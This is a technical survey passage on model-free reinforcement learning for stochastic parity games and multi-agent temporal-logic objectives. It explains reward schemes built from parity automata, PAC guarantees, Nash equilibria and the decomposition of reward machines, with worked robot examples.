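A deterministic parity automaton has no choices for an opponent to exploit, and it can express every omega-regular objective. It assigns each transition a number, called its colour, and accepts a run if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. With only the colours 0 and 1, this is the Büchi condition. For FG ¬request ∨ GF delivery, one state and three colours are enough:

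- a step with a delivery has colour 3;
- a step with a request and no delivery has colour 2;
- any other step has colour 1.

If deliveries recur, the largest recurring colour is 3 and the automaton accepts. If only requests recur, it is 2 and the automaton rejects. If both stop, it is 1 and the automaton accepts.

In the product of the game and this automaton, both players have optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless, so neither needs any memory beyond the automaton's state. When P is known, a program can compute the value, but unlike for MDPs, no known algorithm always does so in polynomial time. Recent work on exact solutions includes *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) and *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026).

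### Turning colours into rewards

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) extends the terminal-state scheme to games by using two terminal states, one for success and one for failure. With k colours numbered from 0, a transition of colour i ends the run with probability ε^(k−i), in success if i is odd and in failure if i is even. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

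In the request example, k is 4. With ε = 0.01, each delivery ends the run in success with probability 0.01, each unanswered request ends it in failure with probability 0.0001, and each other step ends it in success with probability 0.000001. If ε is small enough, the largest recurring colour is therefore the most likely to end the run once it has settled.

Hahn and colleagues prove that, for any two memoryless policies, the probability of ending in success converges to the satisfaction probability as ε goes to zero. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, each player's optimal policy in the new game is also optimal in the original one when ε is small enough.

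The threshold again depends on the environment. Suppose the colleague can send 1,000 requests for every one the robot answers. With ε = 0.01, the run ends in failure between two deliveries with a probability of nearly 0.1, and the next delivery ends it in success with probability 0.01. The run therefore ends in success only about 9% of the time, although it satisfies the formula with certainty, so the agent again prefers the chute. With ε = 0.0001, the run ends in success about 91% of the time.

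The proof also bounds the error by ε times the expected number of steps before the run settles, which is too small. If the robot settles into the exchange with its colleague after one step, the bound is 0.01, but the true error is about 0.91. The limit theorem still holds, because a separate lemma shows that the error in the settled part of the run goes to zero as ε does.

Because every transition can end the run, the value equations have only one solution. Loops such as the one between hall and mat therefore can't keep inflated values, as they can in the terminal-state scheme for MDPs. The agent can then use minimax Q-learning, which updates a table as Q-learning does but takes the next state's largest entry if the controller moves there and its smallest if the opponent does. It converges to the value of the new game.

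Bozkurt and colleagues never end the run. A visit to a state of colour c earns ε^(k−c) if c is odd and nothing if c is even, and in both cases it multiplies all later rewards by 1 − ε^(k−c). The two schemes therefore give the same equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = [ε^(k−c) if c is odd, else 0] + (1 − ε^(k−c)) · (expected value of the next state).

The two versions rank policies identically and have the same threshold. The discounted version replaces a rare reward of 1 with frequent small rewards, which makes individual returns less noisy.

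Bozkurt and colleagues criticise the terminal states because the number of episodes needed for learning grows exponentially with the number of colours. They acknowledge that their own scheme has a related weakness. With ε = 0.01 and seven colours, the discount factor for colour 0 is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, and a run whose largest recurring colour is 1 earns a reward of 10⁻¹² per visit. They therefore start with one colour and add others only when the learner needs them.

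They also propose an approximate method for tasks that the controller can complete by eventually focusing on one colour. The request example is not such a task, because the colleague decides whether deliveries recur. They report that both methods clearly outperform existing ones on robot navigation tasks.

Their preliminary work, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), used Rabin automata with separate rewards for each pair. The method is exact in the limit for one pair, but for several pairs it gives only a lower bound on the value. This bound can be useless in the request example, because each half of the formula is one pair and the colleague can defeat either half taken alone.

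### Learned policies against their best opponent

Hahn and colleagues tested their scheme on 14 games. After learning, they fixed the controller's policy and computed the best opponent against it exactly. This is a much stronger test than playing against the opponent that learned at the same time, which may have learned badly. The results below are averages over three runs:

| Game | States | True value | Learner's estimate | Learned policy against its best opponent | ε | Time in seconds |
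|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on coin sequences | 1,745 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Cop and robber, with a safety rule and random moves | 150 | 13/15 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Placing digits to enlarge a difference | 99,241 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Two robots on a grid | 45,784 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 1,031 |

In the last game, the learner's estimate was higher than what the policy achieved. The true value was 1 in eleven of the fourteen games and 0 in another. Twelve of the games used only the colours 0 and 1, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the scheme works with many colours.

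Parity automata can also help when there is no opponent. On the task with the boxes of chocolates, learning took 1,524 seconds with an LDBA and 13 seconds with a parity automaton and the two terminal states, because the agent no longer had to learn when to jump. On a shooting task, learning took 0.4 seconds with an LDBA and more than 2,000 seconds with a parity automaton.

For MDPs, Hahn and colleagues also give a version that avoids the higher powers of ε. A small random device guesses when the run has settled, then checks for the largest colour. An opponent who sees this guess can exploit it just like an LDBA's jump. For example, he can produce colour 3 until the device treats only colours 2 and 3 as relevant, then switch to colour 1 forever. The controller has then succeeded, but the device doesn't count the success because colour 3 never appears again.

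### Guarantees from samples

An MDP is a stochastic game in which the opponent has no choices, so the impossibility results for single agents also apply to games. As in MDPs, a known lower bound on p_min helps. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use such a bound in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* to give what they describe as the first PAC algorithm for stochastic games. It handles the objective of reaching a goal, using the same kind of lower and upper estimates as in MDPs.

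The new difficulty comes from loops that both players can keep going. Suppose the robot controls the hall, where it can take a ramp that succeeds with probability 0.6 or go to the mat. An attendant controls the mat, where he can send the robot on a route that succeeds with probability 0.9 or back to the hall. The upper estimates of the success probability start at 1. The mat's estimate falls to 0.9, the smaller of the attendant's two options. The hall's estimate then falls to 0.9, the larger of the robot's two options, and both estimates stay there. But the attendant can send the robot back every time, so the hall's true value is 0.6, the probability of succeeding by the ramp. The algorithm finds such loops in its samples and lowers the upper estimate to the value of the controller's best exit.

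On realistic benchmarks, the algorithm often gave reasonably precise intervals within minutes. An earlier algorithm for MDPs could need to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on a chain of 12 states. If the learner also knows how many successors each action has, it can stop looking for undiscovered exits once it has seen all the successors.

Ashok and colleagues assume that the learner can choose the opponent's actions during training or that the opponent "plays fairly". Their guarantee does not cover an opponent that saves its best move until after training, because that move never appears in the data.

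In an MDP, a result about reaching a goal extends to other formulas, because it is enough to reach the states from which success is certain, but this does not hold in games. Suppose the formula is GF charger and the robot stands at a charger. At each step, a guard can leave it there or send it down a ramp, which leads with probability 0.5 to a dock where it charges forever and otherwise to a stairwell where it can never charge again. The guard's best move is the ramp, so the value is 0.5. Success is certain only from the dock, but if the objective were to reach the dock, the guard would leave the robot at the charger and the computed value would be 0. Wen and Topcu (2016) obtained a PAC guarantee for formulas with deterministic Büchi automata, but their learner must know in advance which transitions exist.

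### Agents with shared or conflicting formulas

Agents that share a goal and observe the full state act like a single agent whose action is the list of all their actions. The theory of MDPs then applies, including the use of LDBAs, but ten robots with four actions each have more than a million joint actions. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a group on several formulas at once. They define an optimal joint policy as one that maximizes a weighted sum of the satisfaction probabilities, so it can neglect one formula. With equal weights, a joint policy that satisfies two formulas with probabilities 1 and 0.2 scores higher than one that satisfies each with probability 0.55.

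When each agent tries only to satisfy its own formula, a common criterion is the Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its satisfaction probability by more than ε by changing its policy alone. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) search for equilibria in which the agents' average satisfaction probability is as high as possible.

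Suppose two robots have to pass through a narrow corridor from opposite ends. If they take turns, the first succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. The second could raise its probability to 0.95 by pushing in first, so taking turns is not an equilibrium by itself. It becomes one if the first robot would respond by blocking the corridor, which lowers the second robot's probability to 0.3. To check whether a combination of strategies like this is an equilibrium, the algorithm estimates how well a deviating agent could do if all the others worked against it, which is the value of a two-player game between that agent and the rest.

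The algorithm tries candidates with high estimated success first, and with high probability the joint policy it returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The specifications cover only tasks that end. An ε-Nash equilibrium can also rely on threats that aren't credible. For example, it may depend on the first robot's threat to block the corridor, even though the robot may have to give up its own task to do so.

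### Dividing one task among a team

In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021) split a team's reward machine into one machine per agent. The designer lists which events each agent can observe. An agent's machine keeps the transitions for those events and merges states connected only by other events.

For example, one robot must press a button to open a door before a second robot can fetch the mail behind it. The team's machine requires the event "button" before the event "mail". If the first robot observes "button" and the second observes both events, the second robot's machine also requires the button first. Running the two machines side by side, with both advancing when a shared event occurs, reproduces the team's machine. If the second robot observes only "mail", its machine accepts the mail at any time, and the two machines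 together no longer enforce the order.

Neary and colleagues prove that if the combined machines are bisimilar to the team's machine and the agents register shared events simultaneously, the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its part. Two machines are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that every event leads from matched states to matched states and both machines complete together. A program can check bisimilarity before training.

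The probabilities don't simply carry over, because one agent's failures may coincide with another's or not. If V₁, …, V_N are the agents' probabilities of completing their parts when the whole team acts, the team's probability V satisfies

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

Two robots that each succeed with probability 0.9 give a team probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Ten robots at 0.95 each guarantee only 0.5.

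Each agent trains alone while the program simulates its teammates' events. In three grid-like settings, this made learning about ten times faster than with a central learner. But an agent that maximizes the probability of completing its own part of the task may harm the team. If two buttons open two different doors, the first robot learns to press whichever button is easier to reach, even if its door leads the second robot onto a slippery ramp.

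In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2025) train policies that receive the tasks' automata as input, so a team can take on new tasks without further training. The agents train together but act separately, and the learned value functions help assign tasks to agents. In the experiments, agents learned to hold a door open for a teammate. A team trained on separate parts of the task would do this only if the designer had listed it as an event.

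### When all agents learn at once

If two robots each run ordinary Q-learning and treat the other as part of the environment, the transition probabilities each one faces change as the other learns. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes fixed probabilities, so it doesn't apply. Even if both robots settle on fixed policies, the result can be poor. Suppose they succeed only if they choose the same door, with probability 0.6 at the left door and 1 at the right. If both have learned to go left, neither gains by switching alone, so the team stays at 0.6.

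The available proofs avoid this problem in different ways:

| Setting | What "optimal" means | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Controller against an opponent | the best probability guaranteed against every opponent | minimax Q-learning converges to the value of the reward game if the learner keeps trying every action of both players; ε must be below an unknown threshold |
| Team with a weighted sum (Hammond and colleagues) | the highest weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities | joint training converges, but in general only to a policy that small changes cannot improve |
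| Agents with their own formulas (Jothimurugan and colleagues) | no agent gains more than ε by deviating alone | a central program finds and checks the joint policy, with high probability of being right |
| One reward machine per agent (Neary and colleagues) | each agent maximizes the probability of its own part | each agent faces fixed probabilities because its teammates are simulated; the bounds on V apply to the team only if the simulated events match the real ones |
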